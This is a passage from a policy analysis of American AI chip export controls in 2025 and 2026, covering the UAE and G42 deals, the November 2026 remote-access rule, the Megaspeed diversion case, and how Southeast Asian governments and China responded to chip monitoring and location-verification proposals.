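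| May 2025 | A planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi | American companies run the data centres, the Emirates tighten rules against diversion and finance American data centres at least as large |
| November 2025 | Approval for G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips | Security and reporting requirements |
| July 2026 | Chips without a licence for the Emirati government, G42 and eight American companies | G42's approval lapses in April 2027 unless it becomes an American company or wins renewal |

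Microsoft's 2024 agreement with G42 made Microsoft, rather than an American agency, responsible for holding G42 to its promises. The two companies consulted the American and Emirati governments but did not publish the full terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much monitoring G42 accepted.

The size of the campus deal is also uncertain. The official announcements gave its electrical capacity but no number of chips. Press reports at the time gave a figure of up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. That November, the Commerce Department approved far fewer, 35,000, along with the same number for the Saudi company Humain.

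The July 2026 rule moved the Emirates into the group of countries treated most favourably under American export rules. Abu Dhabi had lobbied for this for years, while earlier administrations feared that chips would leak to China, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. The rule only widened the exceptions to licence requirements, and BIS must approve each recipient by name, according to National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026), although press coverage described the change as ending licences for the Emirates. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) adds that Emirati state-owned corporations do not count as part of the government under the rule.

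The reasons BIS gave for easing exports to the Emirates went well beyond chip security. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that BIS cited decades of joint work against Iran and its allies, Emirati help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, as well as the Emirates' commitment to prevent diversion. Critics suspected other motives. The rule promised favourable review for MGX, a state-backed Emirati investor that had used a digital currency issued by a Trump family business for a $2 billion investment. ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify. With so many possible reasons, it is hard to tell how much the Emirates'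 acceptance of security conditions contributed to the concession.

The conditions have also become more demanding. In 2024 G42 had to change its equipment, and by 2026 it faced a clause that might require it to become an American company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such a clause and did not know what would satisfy it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake. G42 replied that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all applicable requirements. The approval lasts only 270 days, so Washington can add conditions at each renewal.

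### The rule of November 2026

The Diffusion Rule capped how many chips most countries could import. Its replacement, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is mainly about who uses them. Any company needs an American licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a covered company. A covered company is one with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or an embargoed country such as China, so the Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company is covered.

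A total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000 is equivalent to about 758 H100 chips, at 15,832 TPP each. The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, rounds this to 750. VOA's figure of 330 refers to newer, faster chips. The Diffusion Rule's allowance for small orders was more than twice the 12,000,000 TPP, as WilmerHale notes.

It is unclear how the limit applies when an operator has several Chinese customers. National Law Review (2026) describes a limit on the access of "a company", while WilmerHale describes counting the access that covered companies receive. An operator that rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies would be below the limit if it applies to each company separately, and above it if it applies to their combined access.

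Sellers must collect records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot supply enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use. The duty extends past the immediate customer and, according to Holland & Knight, can apply when a customer from a permitted country trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Compute is thus monitored without inspectors, because the data centre discloses its customers to the seller, which is accountable to the US government.

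Operators that already serve covered companies on this scale have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

The rule also requires a licence for all advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. American-owned companies in these countries are exempt if their suppliers send BIS monthly reports on the chips and the parties involved. The exemption does not cover remote access, so an American cloud provider still needs permission to rent a large cluster to a Chinese company. Holland & Knight describes a new licence requirement for the Emirates with an exception for approved buyers, but the July rule already contained both the requirement and the exception.

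The table applies the rule to four operators that want more chips and also want to rent 1,000 H100s, or about 15.8 million TPP, to one Chinese company.

| Operator | Licence to buy chips for other customers? | Licence to serve the Chinese company? |
|---|---|---|
| German company in Germany | No | Yes |
| Singaporean company in Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| American-owned company in Singapore | No, but its supplier must report monthly | Yes |
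| G42 in the Emirates | No, until April 2027 | Yes |

The US chip export rules put a local company in Singapore at a disadvantage against an American rival there, even if neither has a Chinese customer. The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* describes this as a two-tier environment. Companies can still rent from American cloud providers, so the country need not lose access to AI. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, says the damage is to "the ambition to be the place where the computing sits".

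The rule also gives host governments a reason to cooperate, even if they are not applying for licences. When BIS reviews a licence application for one of the five countries, it will consider how effective that country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement. A Malaysian company's application could fail because Malaysian officials ran export controls poorly or did not work well with BIS.

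BIS also claims that some past arrangements were already illegal under an older rule, which it says covers cases where a Chinese company was the main remote user of a data centre. It advises companies in breach to report themselves. Yet BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules. Morrison Foerster calls the new claims contestable, and whether BIS has the authority for all this is a question for the legal analysis. The practical risk for host governments is that a data centre they approved under one reading of American rules may have broken them under another.

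### Megaspeed

The five-country list followed a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across Southeast Asia. Megaspeed allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments to Chinese companies through its subsidiaries (Ang 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). It denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections. After reports of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026, four days before BIS put the rule on public display.

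Singapore's police and customs had begun investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 over suspected false declarations about servers. According to Josephine Teo, Singapore's digital minister, her government learned only around June 2025 that BIS was also interested in the company, when BIS wanted to carry out an end-use check. American officials then visited. Singapore also wanted help in return. CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* reports that Singapore asked the American server maker Super Micro for information about the transactions, received very little, and told American officials of the difficulty. Singapore's home affairs ministry has said that the US Justice Department and the FBI gave little help despite repeated requests.

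Singapore let American officials inspect a site on its territory but struggled to get records from an American company. Teo declined to speculate about why, and law enforcement agencies often have good reasons to withhold information. Still, a government that opens its data centres to inspection can fairly expect the supplier country to help trace what its companies sold.

The case also shows how little a single visit can settle. After the 2025 check, investigations in Singapore and the United States continued into late 2026. An inspector in Singapore could not have seen what Indonesian officials found in 2026, when they raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary at the FBI's request. The server racks there were unused and did not contain the expected chips, which suggested that nobody had ever installed the chips there.

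### Replies from the five countries and the Emirates

None of the four Southeast Asian governments openly refused to comply with the November rule or took countermeasures, although Beijing threatened countermeasures of its own. The four governments differed in what they offered and how much they could deliver.

Singapore's leaders first tried to limit the accusation. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, a digest of news reports, reports Wong's explanation that most advanced chips recorded as sold to Singapore never enter the country. In 2025 figures, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but companies there used only 1% of the chips. Wong thought Singapore could manage a loss of transit trade and was more concerned about chips for local companies. He said his government tracks those chips and knows how data centres use them.

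This helps explain his offer of American checks. Most of the chips that worry Washington are outside Singapore, so a visit to the country's own data centres exposes only a small part of the trade and might clear its name. Singapore refuses to enforce other countries' export controls for a different reason. It prosecutes companies for breaking its own laws, including by making false declarations, but doesn't want to become responsible for enforcing every American restriction on a third country. Even so, The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls* reports a joint statement in which two ministries said they do not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around foreign export controls.

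The offer led quickly to negotiation. On 17 November Teo spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the American under secretary who heads BIS, and the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for Singaporean users, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*. Two weeks later, in a briefing reported by The Straits Times, Helberg praised Singapore's cooperation and said he wanted it to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". He promised continued access for "trustworthy entities", a term that leaves Washington free to decide company by company.

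Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in data centres since 2021, partly because Chinese companies wanted to rent chips there. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to comply with the American rules and said he would pass on the requirements to all 117 approved projects once the US government explained them. But he said Malaysia had not received evidence of illegal re-exports by data centre tenants, and he wanted names and shipping documents before acting.

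Malaysia had begun introducing its own controls before the November rule. In July 2025, while Washington was considering restrictions on the country, the trade ministry announced that anyone exporting or transshipping advanced American AI chips needed a permit and had to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The permit requirement applies to chips leaving Malaysia, but not to chips that stay there and are rented by customers abroad. Just before the November rule, Johari said that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, and officials began checking whether imported chips had since left the country.

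The two figures are more useful together. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100s should draw about 10 megawatts. If an operator reports importing that many but the site draws 2 megawatts, most of the chips are either idle or somewhere else. The test would catch an empty building like the one in Indonesia, but it would not identify the customers. The data would go to the Malaysian government, which could decide how much to share with Washington. On the scale of responses used here, this is partly adoption as domestic law, and it exposes less to a foreign power than American visits would.

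Thailand's vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said her country was prepared for the rule, did not want to be a hub for transshipment to China, and would look more closely at data centres. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking companies how it would affect investment. Neither government has the legal tools that Singapore and Malaysia have. Maria Monica Wihardja, a researcher quoted by CNA, notes that Thailand has not fully implemented its export control framework and that Indonesia relies on scattered customs and trade laws. When either government expresses support for the rule, it may be promising more than its officials can enforce. But Indonesia raided Megaspeed's office while its public position was still cautious, so it has cooperated more than its statement suggests.

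The public record is too thin to say how Brazil and Israel responded. Their interests differ from those of Southeast Asia, since Israel's problem is the treatment of its chip designers, not a licence for its data centres. The Emirati state news agency, WAM, reported on 18 November that a senior Emirati official had reaffirmed his country's commitment to international partnerships and secure technology (*Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco*, 2026). His statement concerned the alliance with Washington more than the rule.

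The response to this rule was quieter than the protests in January 2025, but that does not mean governments had come to like American controls. The European objectors had little to lose by speaking in January 2025, because a new administration was about to take office and companies had four months before they had to comply. The November 2026 rule took effect within days, during a smuggling scandal, and threatened countries that tolerated evasion. A Southeast Asian government that protested might have appeared to defend smugglers.

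### What Pax Silica membership bought

Singapore and the Emirates also belong to Pax Silica, a group that the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Singapore signed the founding declaration, and the Emirates joined the next month. The declaration is non-binding, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore joins US-led multilateral 'Pax Silica' partnership on artificial intelligence*. *Pax Silica* (Varghese, 2026) told Gulf readers that members would get preferred access to advanced chips while others faced tighter controls. The Emirati minister who signed, Saeed Al Hajeri, spoke of seats at the table, faster American approval of Emirati investments and access to technology that many countries lack, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026).

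On 15 November 2026 in San Francisco, the United States signed a further declaration with nine other members: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. They agreed that protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure was a shared task, and planned five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and AI security. In the text, published in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they reaffirm cooperation on enforcing "our respective policies". That wording is compatible with Wong's position because it lets each government help the others without adopting their export controls.

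Singapore signed a declaration of trust with Washington on the same day that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a chip rule listing it as a diversion risk, in the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule gave Singapore the same licence requirement as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, none of which signed in San Francisco. Israel, a founding member, got neither the Emirates' new status in July nor "authorized" status for its chip designers in November. The Emirates have better terms, but the reasons BIS gave were mostly about Iran, trade and investment.

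Whether a data centre needs a licence to receive chips depends more on who owns it than on membership of Pax Silica. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can receive them without a licence, while a Singaporean-owned one in Singapore cannot. This may be partly because the State Department runs Pax Silica but the Commerce Department issues the licences, so a promise from one was a weak guarantee of what the other would do. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the new rule, which WilmerHale sees as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

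Membership may still benefit Singapore. It provides regular meetings with American officials, and the working groups are supposed to produce results within six months. Licence decisions will be a better measure of its value. If BIS approves applications from Singaporean companies faster or more often than comparable ones from Malaysia, membership may have helped, though Singapore's stronger enforcement could also explain the difference.

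### Shared fear or dependence

One way to tell whether a government accepts monitoring out of shared fear or dependence is to ask whether it would still accept monitoring if it needed American chips less. The replies so far fit dependence better, at least in Southeast Asia. Ministers in Singapore spoke about reputation, the rule of law and access to chips. Johari said the rules would give investors clear direction. Thailand's minister came closest to naming a danger, but it was a reputation for transshipment, not what China might do with the chips. Wihardja describes the region's governments as trying to stay neutral and attract data centre investment from both the United States and China.

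A government that fears China might, however, avoid saying so because China is its largest trading partner. The scope of its domestic rules is better evidence of its motives. Malaysia's 2025 permit requirement applies to AI chips of American origin. A government worried about dangerous AI in the wrong hands would want to control equally powerful chips from any country, whereas one worried about losing its supply would control only the chips its supplier cares about. This evidence is not conclusive yet, because Huawei makes so few chips that a broader rule would cover little more.

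Singapore seems to have investigated Megaspeed partly on its own initiative, because the investigation began before the government knew of BIS's interest in the company. But Singapore was already under some US pressure, since members of Congress had publicly questioned its role in chip sales a few weeks earlier. The suspected offence was also a false declaration, which a trading hub has reason to punish to protect its reputation. This motive is separate from fear of China and dependence on Nvidia, and it could sustain some cooperation even if other chip suppliers appeared. It would support honest customs records much more reliably than the exclusion of Chinese customers.

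The threat the Emirates share with Washington is Iran, while the chip controls are aimed at China. Emirati help against Iran seems to have earned Washington's trust on China. The Emirates had needed licences and gained an exemption, whereas Singapore and Malaysia had bought chips without licences and lost that freedom. Because the Emirates were rewarded for joining and the Southeast Asian states faced a penalty for refusing, the Southeast Asian states have more reason to leave if they find another supplier.

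Three dates in 2027 will provide stronger evidence. Public comments on the rule close on 19 January, and detailed objections from host governments or their companies would show which conditions they had accepted only because they had no choice. By 17 February, operators must have a licence to keep serving large Chinese customers. If a host government helps BIS find operators that continue without one, it will be giving up business, though perhaps to protect its chip supply. In April the Emirates may have to choose between keeping control of G42 and preserving the company's easy access to chips. If they let G42 become American, dependence will be a likelier explanation than fear of a common enemy, which would be a poor reason to give up a national company.

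## Observed responses: China as the target of chip monitoring

American export controls are meant to keep the best AI chips out of China, yet Beijing let American officials inspect Chinese companies after Washington set a penalty for refusing. Beijing has been much more hostile to chips that might report their own location. Comparing the two responses helps separate its objection to inspection from its other motives.

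### End-use checks after October 2022

BIS officers at American embassies carry out end-use checks on some buyers before a shipment and on others afterwards, according to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*. Matthew Axelrod, then the American official in charge of export enforcement, told the Senate that Beijing had allowed no checks for more than two years before October 2022. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears* summarises his testimony.

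On 7 October 2022, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of AI chips to China and set deadlines for foreign governments to allow its checks on companies. If a government had not allowed a check within 60 days of a request, BIS could put the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to buy. After another 60 days without a check, BIS would begin moving the company to the Entity List, where it needs a licence for controlled goods and often cannot get one. A company could therefore face blacklisting after about four months because its government had not acted.

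Checks soon resumed. On 16 December 2022 BIS removed 26 Chinese companies and institutions from the Unverified List because it had verified them, according to its *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022). Its *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023) reports another 27 Chinese removals in August 2023. Axelrod told the senators that his officers had completed more than 90 checks in China since the new policy. China's foreign ministry welcomed the August removals as proof that the two countries could settle specific concerns through "communication based on mutual respect", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Applauds US Decision to Drop Companies From Unverified List* (2023).

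The easing of pandemic restrictions may also explain China's improved cooperation. In September 2024 Axelrod himself dated the improvement to the end of China's lockdowns, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China’s cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). But China began to lift its Covid restrictions only in early December 2022, and BIS must have carried out most of the checks that led to that month's removals before then. The penalty therefore probably did more than the reopening to get the first checks scheduled.

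Russia faced the same deadlines but still blocked the checks. In December 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List for this reason (*Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List*, 2022). Russia was already under heavy export controls over its invasion of Ukraine, so its companies had much less American trade left to lose than Chinese companies did.

Beijing kept cooperating even though Washington was tightening other controls. On the day of the first removals, BIS blacklisted 21 Chinese organisations involved in AI chips. It also blacklisted the memory-chip maker YMTC, which had been on the Unverified List, for reasons unconnected with blocked checks. Cooperation could remove one ground for blacklisting but gave no protection against others. It also did not guarantee that BIS could verify every company. In December 2023 BIS removed four more Chinese companies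 from the Unverified List (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Removes 4 Chinese Companies From Unverified List*, 2023), and a few days later it added 13 that it had been unable to verify (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Companies to Unverified List*, 2023).

It is harder to tell whether access has lasted. The deadlines were still in force in September 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) no longer publicises its work in China as it did in 2023. Its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries but does not give a figure for China. Only 54, about 3%, were pre-shipment visits. More such visits might have been useful in 2026, when the Commerce Department approved New Matrix to buy advanced Nvidia chips. Reporters from The New York Times found the company's listed building near Beijing empty, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips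 approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a weaker version of Nvidia's H100, designed for China under American export limits. In April 2025 the US government stopped its sale there. On 9 May Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a way to confirm their location. The government then reversed the H20 ban as part of a wider trade deal, and by late July Nvidia had reportedly ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC.

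On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced that it had summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20 and supply proof. Asia Times reports that the regulator justified the summons by saying that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips and that American AI experts had confirmed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Nvidia replied the same day that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely.

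Unlike the summons, the denial and the bill, the alleged shutdown function is not a matter of record. Even the wording of the charge varies. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes a translation in which the experts had revealed that the chips already "have location tracking" and can be shut down remotely. This is a stronger claim than that the technology is mature, since a mature technology may not be in a particular product. The regulator did not name the experts, and a reader of Schneier's blog quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology, as sceptical because the announcement had so little detail. Chinese commentators went further than the regulator. One wrote that Nvidia might have added tracking already, before Congress had passed anything, because its chips contain encrypted areas that users cannot read.

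That is speculation, but the worry behind it was reasonable. A bill before Congress would have required a location check, and a White House AI plan that same July called for exploring the idea.

Beijing later put direct pressure on buyers of a better chip, Nvidia's H200. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China* reports that Beijing called in its largest technology companies to ask how many they wanted. A month later Beijing told them to pause their purchases, then limited purchases to "special circumstances", which seemed to mean university laboratories.

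### The Chip Security Act in Congress

The bill became less strict as it moved through Congress. Cotton's version gave exporters 180 days to introduce location verification, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, an American research institute. His version also required the government to study stronger measures, such as reducing a chip's performance, and allowed the Commerce Department to require them within two years. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised text in March 2026. That text extends the deadline to a year and allows on-site audits or inventories instead of a location signal, according to clauses quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The Commerce Department would choose the method. Exporters would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a forbidden user.

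The bill had been in Congress for 18 months when the Megaspeed scandal and Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia gave it new momentum. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate had added it and two other bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after 11 days, which increased the pressure. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that Cotton and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren both called for quick action.

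Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose approval the three bills needed agreed on 3 December to include them in the final defence package. Congress had not yet voted on the package, so the Chip Security Act was not law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

Supporters of location checks argue that BIS has too few people to follow chips through a chain of shell companies. Smugglers typically import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them on to China, and the shell company then disappears. A single shipment can contain 10,000 chips, according to a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. With location checks, investigators would know which missing chips to look for. But some critics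 object that by the time software finds a suspicious cluster, a Chinese company will already be using it.

The chip industry's main public objection has been that tracking may not be feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Critics cited by CSIS add that major changes to a chip take two or three years, that some data centres have no outside connection, and that cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that is not reporting may be in storage rather than in China.

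The last of these points seems strong, because a system that treated every silent chip as stolen would produce many false alarms. Later events have undermined the claim that tracking is infeasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's staff told him in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt Nvidia software that can report processors' locations for American government audits.

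Nvidia probably worried more about its customers than about the engineering. CSIS warns that foreign buyers may distrust chips with built-in American monitoring and look for suppliers that seem neutral. It compares the bill with the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan for encryption devices whose keys the government would hold. That plan gave foreign competitors a selling point. CSIS also notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly over fears that the United States could control it through its software.

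In each of those cases buyers could turn to other suppliers. Programmers anywhere could write encryption software, and several countries make fighters. But Huawei, the most obvious alternative to Nvidia, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, by the Epoch AI estimate cited earlier, and China needs most of that itself. So for the next few years, the warning is more convincing about resentment than about lost sales. The warning about lost sales may become more accurate as other chipmakers grow, and a government that resents monitoring has a reason to fund that growth.

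China differs from these buyers because the bill does not require its consent. The duty falls on exporters, and most of the chips it is meant to catch are ones China is not legally allowed to have. China therefore has no inspections to refuse, but it can make the monitoring matter less.

### Substituting Chinese chips

Beijing can encourage its companies to stop buying American chips. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips fell from a peak of 95% to zero by February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but American restrictions caused much of the fall. That month an American official told Congress that, as far as he knew, his department had not yet approved any H200 sales, so low sales until then are not evidence of Chinese demand either way.

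The evidence from later in the year is stronger. According to Cybernews, Reuters reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had won approval to buy more than 400,000 H200s. But *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that "very few" had reached China. If The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* is right that Kessler had been pressing his staff to speed up approvals, American delay is unlikely to explain the gap. In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attributed a "paucity of orders" to China's efforts to build its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Nvidia has since said that it no longer sells the H200 to China.

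Beijing gave up a lot of computing power. In June 2025 Kessler estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year (Zafar, *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). The number of approved H200s was at least twice that. Chinese output has probably grown since, and American officials have an interest in describing their controls as effective, but domestic chips seem unlikely to have filled the whole gap in 2026.

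Substitution has also depended on foreign help. CSIS reports allegations that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC in Taiwan. Chinese chipmakers buy foreign machines too, and the Dutch manufacturer ASML expects China to account for about a fifth of its revenue in 2026. The Match Act targets this dependence. If it works, China will remain short of chips for longer, and its companies will have more reason to look for American ones elsewhere.

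### Smuggling and renting

Chinese companies can get American chips through third countries, either by smuggling them into China or by renting them there. Smuggling is illegal under American law, and prosecutors have described it on a large scale, with $2.5 billion of servers involved in the case against the three men affiliated with Super Micro. Renting was generally lawful until November 2026, so a large company could plan on it much more easily than on smuggling.

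Nvidia began limiting the rental trade before BIS did. In July 2026 it cut off about half of its Asian buyers and told data centre operators that more than half of their business must come from customers outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'*. Investors still seem to have thought the trade was important. The day after BIS announced its rule, two Malaysian companies involved in building data centres, MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, each lost nearly 20% of their market value, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation*. The fall also reflected the new licence requirement for shipments to Malaysia, so it does not measure Chinese demand alone.

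Companies have done the renting and smuggling, and the evidence does not show that the government directed them. But Beijing defends the rental trade. On 1 December its commerce ministry said that the American rule interfered with normal cooperation between China and other countries, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*. Renting is the route most exposed to monitoring, because the November rule makes data centres disclose their customers. Host states and their data centres decide whether renting continues, and Beijing has much less control over them.

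### Retaliation

China can also put economic pressure on the United States, and it has done so more often. Its Unreliable Entity List, which can cut foreign companies off from trade and investment in China, gained two names in 2023, three in 2024 and 76 in 2025, according to WilmerHale's *China Tightens Sanctions and Trade Restrictions Amid US-China Trade Ceasefire* (2026). One of the additions was TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to find out how they were made. China listed it in October 2025 while tightening its export controls on rare earths, according to Fredrikson's *U.S. Tariffs Update* (2025). TechInsights had published analyses of Huawei's chips, so the listing may have been partly a response to that scrutiny.

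China can retaliate in many ways at once. On 5 August 2026, it responded to American restrictions on products from cotton to drones with export controls on drone parts, penalties for American organisations and an investigation of imported office printers. It also stopped its certification bodies from using American firms for follow-up factory inspections, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026).

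China's reply to the November chip rule was milder. Along with its conditional threat of countermeasures, the commerce ministry said it hoped to settle the matter through consultation, Global Times reported. On 19 November Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen. On 24 November China extended its suspension of export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026). The extension was for only two months, whereas the previous suspension had lasted a year.

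On 30 November Beijing announced that exports of advanced robots and their components would require licences from 29 December. It cited national security and did not present the measure as a response to the chip rule, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29*. Washington had banned foreign models of some robots in July and had just announced plans for new tariffs on Chinese goods, so the measure could have been a response to several grievances or to none. The next day, the ministry included the remote-access rule in a long list of complaints, as The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports, but did not name a penalty for it.

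By early December, Beijing had not followed its threat with any countermeasure that it linked to the chip rule. But the rule was less than three weeks old, and the wider trade truce was due to expire in January. Beijing could be saving its response for talks on the truce.

### Sabotage, industry or bargaining

Beijing's behaviour has at least three plausible explanations, and each predicts something different.

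| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of sabotage | Caution about any chip an American company could alter, whatever the state of trade talks | The demand that Nvidia prove the H20 safe | Beijing's defence of renting American chips abroad |
| Industrial policy | Limits on American chips where Chinese ones could replace them, with exceptions where they cannot | H200 purchases only in "special circumstances" | The timing of Beijing's threats |
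| Bargaining | Pressure before talks, relief after concessions | The conditional threat two days before the summit, and the two-month extension | Continued refusal of H200s after Washington approved them |

Fear of sabotage is a credible motive, but it does not seem to be Beijing's main one. Washington restricted Huawei's equipment partly because it feared hidden access, and Beijing can make the same argument about Nvidia. But a government driven mainly by this fear should worry more about chips in Malaysia, where Chinese companies control neither the building nor the network, than about chips in China. Beijing has instead protested against losing access to them. It might distinguish government systems, which it wants to keep free of American chips, from private companies training commercial models. That would explain a ban on official use, but not why Beijing limited purchases by Alibaba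 and Tencent.

Industrial policy explains more of what happened. The regulator summoned Nvidia two days after reports that the company had ordered 300,000 H20s, when Chinese commentators were already worried that H20 sales would hurt Huawei. One commentator concluded that companies using Chinese chips would win in the end. Renting chips abroad also fits this explanation, since it gives AI companies computing power while leaving the market inside China to domestic chipmakers. If this explanation is right, better privacy protection in location checks would do little to change Beijing's mind, because it would still want its companies to buy Chinese chips.

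Bargaining best explains the timing of the threats. It explains the H200 limits less well, because a government that wanted better access would normally take what its opponent offered. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but it kept refusing for most of a year while its companies were short of computing power, which is a lot of harm to accept for a negotiating position.

The explanations can all be partly true. A security charge helps a government that wants to protect its chipmakers, and officials may also believe it. Chinese analysts see similarly mixed motives in Washington. Chen Hong, a scholar quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, attributes the November rule to domestic political pressure and rivalry between American departments. The Huang scandal makes this explanation hard to dismiss and gives Beijing reason to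 doubt that cooperating over chips would secure stable terms.

The end-use checks are a useful comparison because China had little to gain by refusing them. A visit did not threaten a domestic industry, Beijing had a say in when it took place, and a company that passed could come off an export-control list. Location checks would be continuous and outside Beijing's control, and Congress has paired them with a bill to deny China better chips. An offer closer to the one Beijing accepted would give approved Chinese buyers a reliable supply of chips in exchange for scheduled visits. If Beijing accepted, that would show its objection to location checks had been largely about terms, while a refusal would point to industrial policy as the reason, or to concern about secrets held in data centres but not in ordinary warehouses.

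### How far the Chinese case carries

Few governments could copy China's response. China has its own chipmakers, companies large enough to rent clusters abroad, and control of minerals that American factories need. Neither Brazil nor Thailand could go without American chips for a year to help a domestic industry, and neither has much leverage over Washington. China's resistance therefore shows what a strong rival can do, but it is a poor guide to how many other states would like to resist.

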